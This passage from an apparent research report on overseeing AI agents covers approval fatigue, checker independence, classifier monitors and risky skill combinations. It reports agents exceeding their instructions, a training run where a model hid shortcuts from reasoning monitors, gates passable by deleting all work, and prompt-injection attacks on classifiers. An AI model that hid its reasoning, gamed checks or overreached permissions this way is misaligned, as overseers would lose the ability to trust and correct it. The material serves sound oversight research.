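Green also objects that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. It gives a false sense of security, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have questioned, and it shifts blame for errors onto the official who approved the decision. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then submit that evidence to public review.

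### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. In auto mode the share was 2.4%, and it was lower than with manual approval at every level of severity.

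This comparison avoids the experiment's artificial setting but is weaker in other ways. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on riskier systems. A model did the grading. The most serious problem is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates. The comparison agrees with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

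### Small approvals and large decisions

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Only the planted commands show that people approve without looking closely.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes for whole tasks, so they clearly read plans and have opinions about them. But they may reject a plan because its approach is clumsy, not because they detected a danger. Anthropic planted no dangerous plans, so the 39% isn't a detection rate that can be compared with the 13.6%. Plans differ from prompts in frequency, but they are also easier to understand and closer to what the user cares about. The figures don't show which of these differences makes people pay attention.

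Approving a plan also limits an agent's actions less than it appears to. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying within their permissions. If the finance director approves a plan to "match the invoices and resolve discrepancies", the agent may take that to include issuing refunds.

The study therefore supports the claim that attention fails when people approve many small actions in a row. Its results don't show how well people make rare, larger decisions, such as whether to raise the wholesaler's refund limit from €50 to €5,000. The director faces that question once, can take a week over it, and hasn't been asked for 50 other approvals that morning. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible if such reviews are few and look different from everyday prompts. If they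 arrive as one more line of code in the same window, people may catch only about 17% of the bad ones, as testers did early in a session.

### Skill loss among overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a problem that develops more slowly than fatigue and does not go away with rest, which it sums up as "oversight degrades the overseer". A clerk who matches invoices by hand learns which suppliers tend to deliver less than was ordered. After a year of approving the agent's matches instead, the clerk knows less about the suppliers and has only a vague idea of what the agent is doing at any moment. A clerk hired during that year never learns which suppliers deliver short.

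The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, about operators in industrial plants. As a system handles more of the ordinary work, its operators get less practice, but they must still step in when something unusual goes wrong.

Mitchell and her co-authors describe a feedback loop. Developers train models partly on human approval and judge deployed agents by signals such as how often users object. If a tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary without checking it, and developers count that approval as success, training favours more such summaries, which make careful review harder still. Permission systems that learn from a user's past decisions have a similar problem, because repeated approval may reflect habit or a deadline rather than trust.

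The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it in agent oversight is indirect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws mostly on research into older automation, studies of people using chatbots, and developers' accounts of their own work. Jarmak likewise treats applying Bainbridge's idea to software agents as an analogy, not a measured effect. A direct test would measure how many planted errors the same reviewers catch before and after a year of supervising agents.

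One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell's group replies that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is still running. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

### Fewer gates, better placed

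If attention is scarce, a company can request human approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates how more oversight can lead to a worse outcome, using two guards for the same coding agent. One requests approval for five actions, and the user considers each carefully. The other requests approval for hundreds, and by the three-hundredth the user approves a malicious action without noticing.

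Anthropic's detection rates allow a rough version of this comparison. If a guard refers every dangerous action to a reviewer who has already seen 50 or more prompts, the reviewer catches about 5% of them. A guard that prompts rarely enough to keep the reviewer's detection rate at 17% does equally well by referring only 30% of dangerous actions, because 30% of 17% is about 5%. Both results are poor, which suggests that reviewers at the remaining gates also need better information and more time.

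Kale and colleagues (2025), in an experiment Jarmak describes, tested selective review more directly. At a 1% false-alarm rate, having people review only selected cases raised the detection of misbehaving agents by about 15% compared with having them oversee everything. The agents were misbehaving covertly in a test setting, so the size of the gain may differ in ordinary work.

Agents can ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites an Anthropic figure that confining commands to a sandbox, a closed-off area where they can do little damage, cut prompts by 84%. Fewer prompts also give attackers less opportunity to tire reviewers into approving. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates such attacks. The Consensus lists other ways to involve people, such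 as reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions and redirecting an agent in the middle of a task.

Some users already work this way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. However, the interruptions are weak evidence of safety, because the most common reason for them (32%) was to supply missing context or corrections, and another 17% came from users who found the agent slow or excessive.

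For the gates that remain, Mitchell's group proposes changes to both the interface and the job. The reviewer might record a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review a finished batch of related changes instead of one command at a time. An employer can schedule breaks and ensure that whoever approves the work doesn't benefit from its approval.

Experiments that predate current agents support some of these ideas. In a study of 199 people by Buçinca and colleagues, making participants think for themselves before accepting an AI's answer reduced their reliance on wrong answers, while explanations had not. But participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, and most of the benefit went to people who enjoy effortful thinking. A company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction would probably reject the most effective design. In five experiments by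 Vasconcelos and colleagues, people checked more when checking took less effort, which suggests an approach that users may dislike less. For the refund clerk, this could mean showing the order, the delivery note and the amount side by side.

Whether one person can staff such a gate depends on which actions go through it. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken through its API were irreversible. At that rate, the wholesaler's 10,000 daily actions would include 80 irreversible ones, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take under three hours. Ten times the volume would require nearly 27 hours of review a day, which is more than three full-time reviewers could do. Anthropic used a model to make the estimate, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can undo a great deal. A business that sends email and pays refunds would probably have a higher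 share of irreversible actions.

Asking for approval less often does not prevent skill loss and may speed it up. A clerk who sees only unusual refunds loses touch with normal ones and finds it harder to say what makes a refund unusual. Mitchell's group recommends that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks. Matching invoices by hand one morning a week would take a tenth of the clerk's five-day week, and the company would have to count those hours as part of the cost of the gate.

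## Automated checkers and what makes them independent

An automated checker does not tire as a refund clerk does, but it can judge only what someone has equipped it to judge, and it may miss the same problems as the agent or other checkers.

### What each kind of checker can judge

| Checker | What it can judge | What it tends to miss | Effect of more volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Whether a program gives the right output on chosen inputs | Inputs that nobody chose | Rare faults turn up more often |
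| Static analysis | Whether code contains known kinds of fault, without running it | Faults that depend on the data or the purpose | The same blind spot recurs in similar code |
| Proof checker | Whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions | Whatever the stated requirement leaves out | A wrong requirement affects every case |
| Second model | Requirements in ordinary language | Mistakes it shares with the agent | Similar cases bring the same mistake again |

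A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has an 82% chance of passing 200 random tests. If the wholesaler then runs it 10,000 times a day, about ten of those runs will fail.

Static analysis, which reads code without running it, can find faults in code that the tests never run. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe one such fault in their own software in *Bounded Loops*, a study of automated gates for agents' work. The fault was in a condition that the program never evaluated on their type of computer. Their full test suite passed, but a static type checker found the fault.

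A proof checker confirms that every step of a proof follows from the stated assumptions, and it is as reliable on the millionth proof as on the first. But someone must still state the right requirement. Suppose the wholesaler obtains a proof that no single refund exceeds what the customer paid. The proof can be valid while the program refunds the same order every week, because the requirement doesn't limit how many times an order can be refunded.

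A proof may also assume a feature that the software lacks. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that their system would reveal tampering with its log if each entry carried a digital fingerprint of the previous one. The shipped software did not write those fingerprints, and nobody noticed for four releases. A proof checker would have accepted the proof because the theorem was correct.

A second model can judge questions that nobody has turned into a rule, such as whether a customer's complaint deserves a refund. Its verdict depends on the evidence it receives. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) distinguishes hard evidence, which a program can confirm without trusting the agent, from soft evidence, such as the agent's own reasoning. Rerunning the tests produces hard evidence, as does comparing the database before and after the task.

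Some requirements that seem to need judgement can be approximated by rules. The *Bounded Loops* catalogue replaces "readable prose" with an average of at most 25 words per sentence. A program can check that at any volume, but an agent could satisfy it by writing short, meaningless sentences.

### The arithmetic of joint misses

If an action goes ahead only when two checkers both approve it, a dangerous action gets through only when both miss it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation between this joint miss rate and the separate miss rates, m₁ and m₂:

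joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the rate at which both checkers miss an item if their errors are unrelated. The second adds the effect of the correlation ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the checkers miss exactly the same items. If each checker misses 10% of items, the share missed by both is 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1.

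Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers lets us measure independence directly, because the testers and the classifier judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic reports the total for each and how many commands each caught that the other missed. We can find the number of commands on which they agreed by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
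| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If their errors were unrelated, the testers and the classifier would both have missed about 910 × 116 / 1,053 = 100 commands. They both missed 110, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.09, so by this measure their errors were nearly independent. Adding the testers still lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because they caught just six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

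Independence without competence adds little. A second program that also missed 11%, with errors correlated at 0.5 with the classifier's, would have lowered the joint rate to 6.1%. That program would be far less independent than the testers and far more useful. (Anthropic does not say how many different commands it planted. If there were only a few, the correlation is less certain than a sample of 1,053 suggests.)

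Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that requiring approval from another checker never raises the share of bad work that gets through, however poor that checker is. It can only raise the share of good work blocked. If three checkers must all approve and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, together they could block up to 3%, or about 300 of the wholesaler's 10,000 daily actions. Under a majority vote, adding checkers can let more bad work through, because two poor checkers can outvote a good one.

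### Different authors, same mistakes

A designer can separate a checker from the agent in what information the checker receives, who writes it and its requirement, how any model involved is trained, and who can change or overrule it. Each kind of separation can make the checker's errors less like the agent's, but none guarantees this.

Researchers tested separate authorship long before AI agents existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program without consulting each other, and the system runs every version and follows the majority result. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that condition in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

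Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program passed 200 random tests and then ran on the same million inputs. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than 0.1% of the inputs.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed at once. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one had forgotten that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programs from both universities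 shared faults, so separating the programmers had not prevented them from making the same mistakes.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200-test screening. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The programming language made little difference. Shape of Code counts 426 joint failures among the Pascal programs alone and 424 each among the Python and Rust programs, so nearly the same inputs must have caused joint failures in all three groups.

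Voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, while groups of three that voted failed on 131, and about 68% of the possible groups never failed. If the errors had been unrelated, a rough calculation from the same figures suggests that groups of three would have averaged less than one failure per million inputs. Correlation therefore removed most of the theoretical benefit, though many engineers would still welcome the improvement that remained.

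The two studies disagree about the cause of the errors. Ron and colleagues trace most of them to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who had used the same specification, thought it was clear and blamed gaps in the students' grasp of geometry and numerical methods. A clearer specification helps only with errors caused by ambiguity. The wholesaler's refund program and its checker can share a fault if both come from the same unclear paragraph of policy, even when different people write them.

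A company also can't easily prove that its own checkers are independent. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates such software needs. Even showing with 95% confidence that two checkers jointly miss fewer than one item in a million takes about three million trials without a joint miss.

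### Different models, same mistakes

A company that uses one model to check another might buy the checker from a different developer. But developers train their models on overlapping data, and their models' errors overlap too.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did accurate models from different companies. If that pattern has continued, better models will make fewer errors but will have a larger share of them in common.

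Agreement on a wrong answer does not show how often models are wrong at the same time, which is what matters for a gate that only allows or blocks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

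effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2. As the number of judges *k* grows, the result approaches 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, so even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

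Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. The panel also included older models, such as GPT-4o. But other tasks give similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

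Under these conditions, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole panel fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, finds that in open-ended mathematics and programming, all the models failed on the same task 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. When every model is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can help. On multiple-choice questions, there were hardly any items that every model got wrong.

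Gorbett and colleagues asked whether buying from different developers solves the problem. They gave pairs drawn from 15 open models the same claims to judge, and used small classifiers to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A company would do better to measure how often the pair it plans to use accepts the same false claims than to rely on the models having different developers.

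Such a measurement normally requires known right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial way around this. An operator can ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models say yes to both questions, they have made an error together. On three of the test sets, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, and an operator who doesn't know the right answers can't distinguish these from correct responses.

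### Keeping the agent's account from the checker

An agent usually reports success when it finishes a task, and a checker that reads the report may accept it. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) withholds that report from its final check. When the agent declares that it has finished, a fresh checker receives only the original instruction and read-only access to the machine, and must find the result itself. In one run, it found that the calendar contained only eight of the 14 events the user had asked for, although a complete copy was in the downloads folder.

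Yang's group ran the system on 108 long computer tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. The final check passed 68 of the 76 flawed results that reached it, a miss rate of 89%. It also passed 28 of the 29 correct results, so it was not rejecting at random. The checker was good at noticing missing or misplaced files. But most of the flawed results had a wrong value in the right place, and the checker derived the same wrong value from the same sources, which the group calls a common-mode failure. The check was still worth having, because without it the share of fully successful tasks fell from 26.9% to 23.1%.

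These 76 results were incorrect rather than dangerous, so the 89% is weak evidence of how many harmful actions such a check would miss. It does show that separating information removes the agent's persuasive story as a cause of shared error but leaves another cause, a shared interpretation of the task.

The classifier in Claude Code works on a similar principle. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because hostile instructions usually enter through web pages and files. Including both made the classifier worse on Anthropic's test cases. One drawback of removing them is that the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying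 to cancel or made it up.

The classifier has two stages. A quick filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower stage reasons about them and releases those it finds harmless. The slower stage cut the false-block rate on real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%. At the wholesaler, that would reduce wrongly blocked actions from about 850 a day to 40. But the harness now blocked an action only if both stages found it suspect, and the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. As in StateAct, the checker worked from the same request as the agent and made the same mistake of reading too much permission into it.

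Anthropic later had an outside company, Apollo Research, attack the classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic then strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. In a retest that included attacks Anthropic had never seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7%, the 17% and the 11% from the study with testers come from different sets of actions and different versions of the classifier, so there is no single miss rate, and a company would have to estimate its own.

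Other monitors do read the agent's reasoning, in case it reveals a plan that its actions do not. They depend on that reasoning staying candid. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen an improvement. For this reason, Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

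### Control over the checker

A checker cannot constrain an agent that can edit or ignore it. In *Bounded Loops*, the agent works on a task until a gate accepts the result, and the harness stops the run if the agent changes the gate's files. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this structural independence and point out that it does not show whether the checker's errors are related to the agent's. If one model wrote both the work and the checker, both may reflect the same misunderstanding even if the agent cannot edit the checker.

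The checker's verdict must also be binding. Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-or-Stop*, planted faults in programming tasks and counted how often an agent's loop amplified them into work that passed visible tests but failed hidden ones. This happened in 31 of 1,800 cases with no reviewer, in 14 with a reviewer, and in 2 when work could not proceed without passing review. The two setups with a reviewer used nearly the same amount of computation, so most of the drop from 14 to 2 seems to come from the reviewer's power to block work. The experiment covered only 24 tasks and one family of models.

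A check is not independent if the thing being judged supplies the answer, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call a self-attested check. One of their tests ran an installer against a stand-in for a real computer. The stand-in always reported that the installation had worked, so the test could not fail, even though many real computers refuse that installation. The fix is to take the answer from something the subject does not control, as when the wholesaler checks a refund against the bank's record instead of the agent's note that it has paid.

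### Gates that pass when there is nothing to check

The main finding of *Bounded Loops* is that gates can look strict and still accept an empty result. Its catalogue contains 69 tasks in areas such as law, finance and software, each with its own gate. In one task, an agent had to repair a set of accounts. The gate required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both requirements, so an agent could pass by deleting every entry.

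Another gate was meant to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a list of known law reports and checked only the citations that matched. A fictitious case in an unlisted report didn't match, so the gate skipped it and the document passed.

Bhardwaj's group found 47 gate defects in a catalogue that had already passed human review. In 34 of them, the gate accepted defective work. Most of the others were confusions between a bad result and a broken gate. Reviewers missed the defects because each line of each gate was correct. For example, a gate checked that debits equalled credits but didn't require the ledger to contain any entries, so an empty ledger would pass.

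To find the defects, the group deliberately damaged good results and recorded whether the gates detected the damage. Simple programs did some of the damage by deleting or replacing content. Five AI agents that knew each task's purpose but had not seen its gate did the rest. This separation helped the agents find 16 defects, including four in a gate that the simple programs could not test. One of their methods was to keep the heading of a required contract clause and reverse the obligation beneath it.

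After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged results. The group then tested the same gates on a new kind of damage, which kept a document's structure but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of these 60 results (23.3%). The earlier result had measured only how well the repairs handled the damage that prompted them. Three of the 14 passed gates that closely resembled one the group had already fixed for the same fault.

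These numbers come from one catalogue, and the people who wrote the gates also ran the study. But the fault is easy to reproduce. A wholesaler's gate that checks whether "every invoice in the folder matches a delivery" will pass an empty folder, so a skill can pass it by moving difficult invoices elsewhere.

### Whether checking scales with computation

The argument that checking can grow with computation still holds, and some of these findings strengthen it. An operator can correct an error in every copy of a program at once, whereas a lesson that one refund clerk learns has to be taught to the others. Bhardwaj's group turned the 47 defects into permanent tests that run whenever the software changes. Anthropic's strengthened classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

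More capable agents can also make checking easier, because a gate can require them to supply the evidence. An agent may take days to find a proof that a proof checker can confirm quickly. The wholesaler could require every refund request to name the order, the payment and the delivery record. A program would then confirm that all three exist, that the refund is no larger than the payment, and that nobody has refunded the order before. If the records are right, the program catches every violation of those rules, whether there are 10,000 actions a day or a million.

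This argument also holds when checkers make correlated errors. A checker doesn't have to be another language model. A database lookup fails for different reasons than a language model does, and requiring both to approve cannot increase the number of misses. Voting cut failures by two thirds even in Ron's experiment, where the programs' errors were heavily correlated.

Retries weaken the case somewhat, because each time an agent tries another route after a refusal, the checker has another chance to err. If each attempt independently had an 11% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 30% of the time. Claude Code's limit, which brings in a person after three blocks in a row, therefore matters more than it might seem. The 30% figure is pessimistic, since the agent usually looks for a safer method after a refusal.

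Automated checkers face a more serious limit when nobody can write the requirement down. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, and newer models did no better. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. The experts' labels are uncertain too, since *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes that judgements of research ideas often flip once someone has carried the ideas out. More computation would produce more of these verdicts without making them more reliable.

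Much of what the wholesaler's agent does is closer to a refund than to a research proposal, but a person still has to state the requirements for each new procedure. The number of requirements grows with the variety of the work, not with the number of actions. The existing checks can run ten times as often if the agent has ten times as many invoices to match. But if it goes from 400 skills to 4,000, someone has to work out what each new skill must never do, and then find out whether the gate would detect an empty folder.

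## Why approving each part does not approve the combination

Even if someone has worked out what each new skill must never do, and the gate enforces it perfectly, two approved skills can together permit what neither permits alone. Say the wholesaler installs one skill that only reads files, to summarise expense reports, and another that only uses the network, to look up exchange rates. The expense skill can't send anything, and the exchange-rate skill has no company data to send. An agent with both can read the payroll file and post its contents to an outside address.

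Neither skill contains an unsafe procedure like the Git hook described earlier, so a reviewer would be right to approve each one on its own.

### Rules with more than one condition

Spera (2026) puts this into mathematical form in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. A system has a set of abilities and a list of rules, and under each rule, having certain abilities gives the system another. The closure of a set is all the abilities in it plus all those gained by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

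The smallest counterexample has three abilities (reading files, using the network, leaking data) and one rule:

reading files AND using the network → leaking data

The closure of {reading files} is just {reading files}, because the rule's other condition is missing. The same goes for {using the network}. Both sets are safe, but the closure of their union contains the leak.

Checking the parts separately can miss something only if some rule has more than one condition. If every rule had a single condition, anything the combined set could reach would follow step by step from one starting ability, and whichever part contained that ability could reach the same result alone.

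Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew of the phenomenon, and presents the contribution as a precise version of it for AI agents. The theorem doesn't establish how often such cases arise. Spera found rules with more than one condition in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools. Most of these rules are presumably harmless, such as one that requires both a price and a visa check to book a flight.

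### Two secure programs that leak when connected

McCullough (1988) found a subtler version of the problem decades earlier, in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996) work through an example with secret and public messages in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*. They call a program secure if nothing a public user sees lets them rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

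Program A receives secret messages and can send secret messages at any time. At some point it publicly announces "stop", and then whether the number of secret messages it has sent and received so far is odd or even. A is secure because this reveals nothing about the secret messages it received, since it could always have sent one more message and changed the answer. Program B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of announcing it, and is also secure.

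The two programs can be connected so that each one's secret messages go to the other and A's "stop" goes to B. Every message between them then adds one to both counts. If they exchange five messages and nobody else sends any, both announce "odd". If an outsider also sends A one secret message, A has counted six and B five, so A announces "even" and B "odd". A public user who sees different answers knows that someone outside sent a secret message.

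It is still possible to build a secure system from secure parts. Brackin and colleagues prove that if every part has a stronger property, restrictiveness, then the whole has it too. Restrictiveness requires that secret inputs never change anything in a program's state that affects its later public behaviour. Program B isn't restrictive, because a secret message that arrives just before "stop" changes its announcement. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, prove that a related property also carries over from the parts to the whole if there is no feedback between the parts. The example does have feedback, since A and B send messages to each other.

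Neither result is easy to apply to agents. An agent's skills usually share one working context, where any skill's output can influence how the agent uses the others, so feedback is normal. The model also reads that context before it acts, so a secret in it can change what the agent does in public. A company could get something like restrictiveness by keeping secrets away from every agent that writes to outsiders, but it would give up a good deal of useful work.

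### How many combinations are risky

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how common risky pairs are among real skills, using a tool they call SkillReact. They downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, and a program searched each one for signs of eight kinds of access:

- reading files
- writing files
- sending data over the network
- receiving data over the network
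- reading environment settings
- starting other programs
- using credentials
- reading system information

The group calls these capabilities, but they are closer to authority as this report uses the term. The group also listed ten forbidden patterns, such as combining file reading with sending data over the network.

Individually, 869 skills matched a pattern and the other 651 counted as safe. Those 651 form 211,575 pairs and 45,770,725 triples. A reviewer spending one minute on each would need about two working years for the pairs and more than 400 for the triples. Doubling the number of skills would multiply the pairs by about four and the triples by about eight.

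The program flagged 47,075 of the pairs, or 22.25%. Many flags were false alarms, because the program searches for words and code fragments and can treat a phrase like "no API keys needed" as a sign that a skill uses credentials. Two AI models judged a sample of 200 hits, 20 for each pattern, and a human auditor made the final decision on each. After weighting by how common each pattern was, 18.2% of the hits were real risks.

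One pair can match several patterns, and the flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits. Applying the 18.2% rate gives about 14,000 real hits, with a wide statistical uncertainty of roughly 9,000 to 22,000. For the most common pattern, reading files plus sending data out, only two of the 20 sampled hits were real, and one more would have raised the total by about 1,700. A single auditor judged the sample and saw the models' verdicts before deciding. There are fewer distinct risky pairs than real hits, perhaps 8,600, or 4% of all pairs.

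An agent could reach these combinations, but nobody observed them causing harm. The group paired every safe skill with every other, whether or not any user had installed both, and assumed that nothing kept the skills apart. An agent with both skills would still have to use them together in a harmful way. The group also gave six models an openly harmful request and varied only which skills were installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills and in 11 of 18 with a risky pair, so the pair did not make them comply.

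Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, did find that combining skills made harm more likely. They paired skills that find things with skills that change things, in a test environment with simulated effects. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent changed the same item that the finding skill had found. On average, 0% of trials were harmful with the finding skill alone, 1.4% with the changing skill alone, and 33.6% with both, although no request included a harmful instruction. In both studies, models differed widely in whether they acted on the combinations.

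The two results are compatible. The request in Wang's control experiment already described the whole harmful act, so the skills could add nothing to it. In Xie's tests, one skill supplied the target that the other needed.

### One check for every combination

A program doesn't have to check the combinations one by one. With eight kinds of access, a skill can have only 2⁸ = 256 profiles, even in a registry of two million skills. The program can therefore merge the profiles of all installed skills into one and compare that with the ten forbidden patterns. If the merged profile matches none of them, no pair, triple or larger group of those skills does either. For the wholesaler's 400 skills, this one comparison replaces millions of separate checks.

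SkillReact includes a checker of this kind. When a user installs a skill, the checker reports only the patterns that the new skill completes. It blocks the installation if any of them is critical and otherwise gives a warning. The check takes less than a millisecond, even with all 1,520 skills installed.

Spera's more general rules, in which one gained ability can lead to another, can also be checked quickly, in time proportional to the size of the rule list. Spera classifies the related problem of deciding whether an unsafe set would become safe if any one member were removed as intractable. This appears to be an error, because a program can run the same fast check on the whole set and then again with each member left out.

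The counting argument is therefore wrong about how much work checking takes. But as skills accumulate, the merged profile comes to include every kind of access, and the check stops being informative. Wang's program found signs of sending data over the network in 70.5% of all 1,520 skills and of reading files in 45.6%. At those rates, five skills picked at random would between them show both signs at least 95% of the time. Once the profile includes every kind of access, a check that reports every pattern present flags every collection. If there are ten patterns, a check that reports only newly completed ones can raise at most ten alarms as the collection grows. Once all ten are complete, it raises no more, however many skills are added.

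The wholesaler would already have this problem in January, before its agent had saved any skills. The agent's ten original tools let it both read files and send mail, which is the forbidden pattern.

It would help to use finer categories, splitting "reading files" into "reading payroll" and "reading delivery notes", and "sending data" into "writing to suppliers" and "writing to the bank". With 40 categories the check would still be almost instant, but someone would have to decide which of the 780 possible pairs to forbid. The company could also divide the skills among separate agents or sessions, since the helper that answers suppliers' questions doesn't need to read payroll. Both approaches depend on each agent's access staying fixed. Once agents can pass permissions to one another, no program can predict in every case what an agent may eventually be able to access.

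Some dangerous combinations involve no new access, so even a finer check of access would miss them. In another of Xie's tests, the agent was asked to install a harmful skill. It installed the skill in 1.1% of trials on average, but in 83.9% when a security-review skill had first endorsed it. The endorsement gave the agent a reason to trust the harmful skill without giving it any new access.

A third test measured how often agents approved risky requests. They approved 15.7% when given unrelated background material and 34.0% when a skill had supplied an assessment that sounded like authorisation. However, ordinary background material related to the request alone raised the rate to 27.0%, so most of the increase may not have depended on the skill's assessment.

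### Judging the path instead of the set

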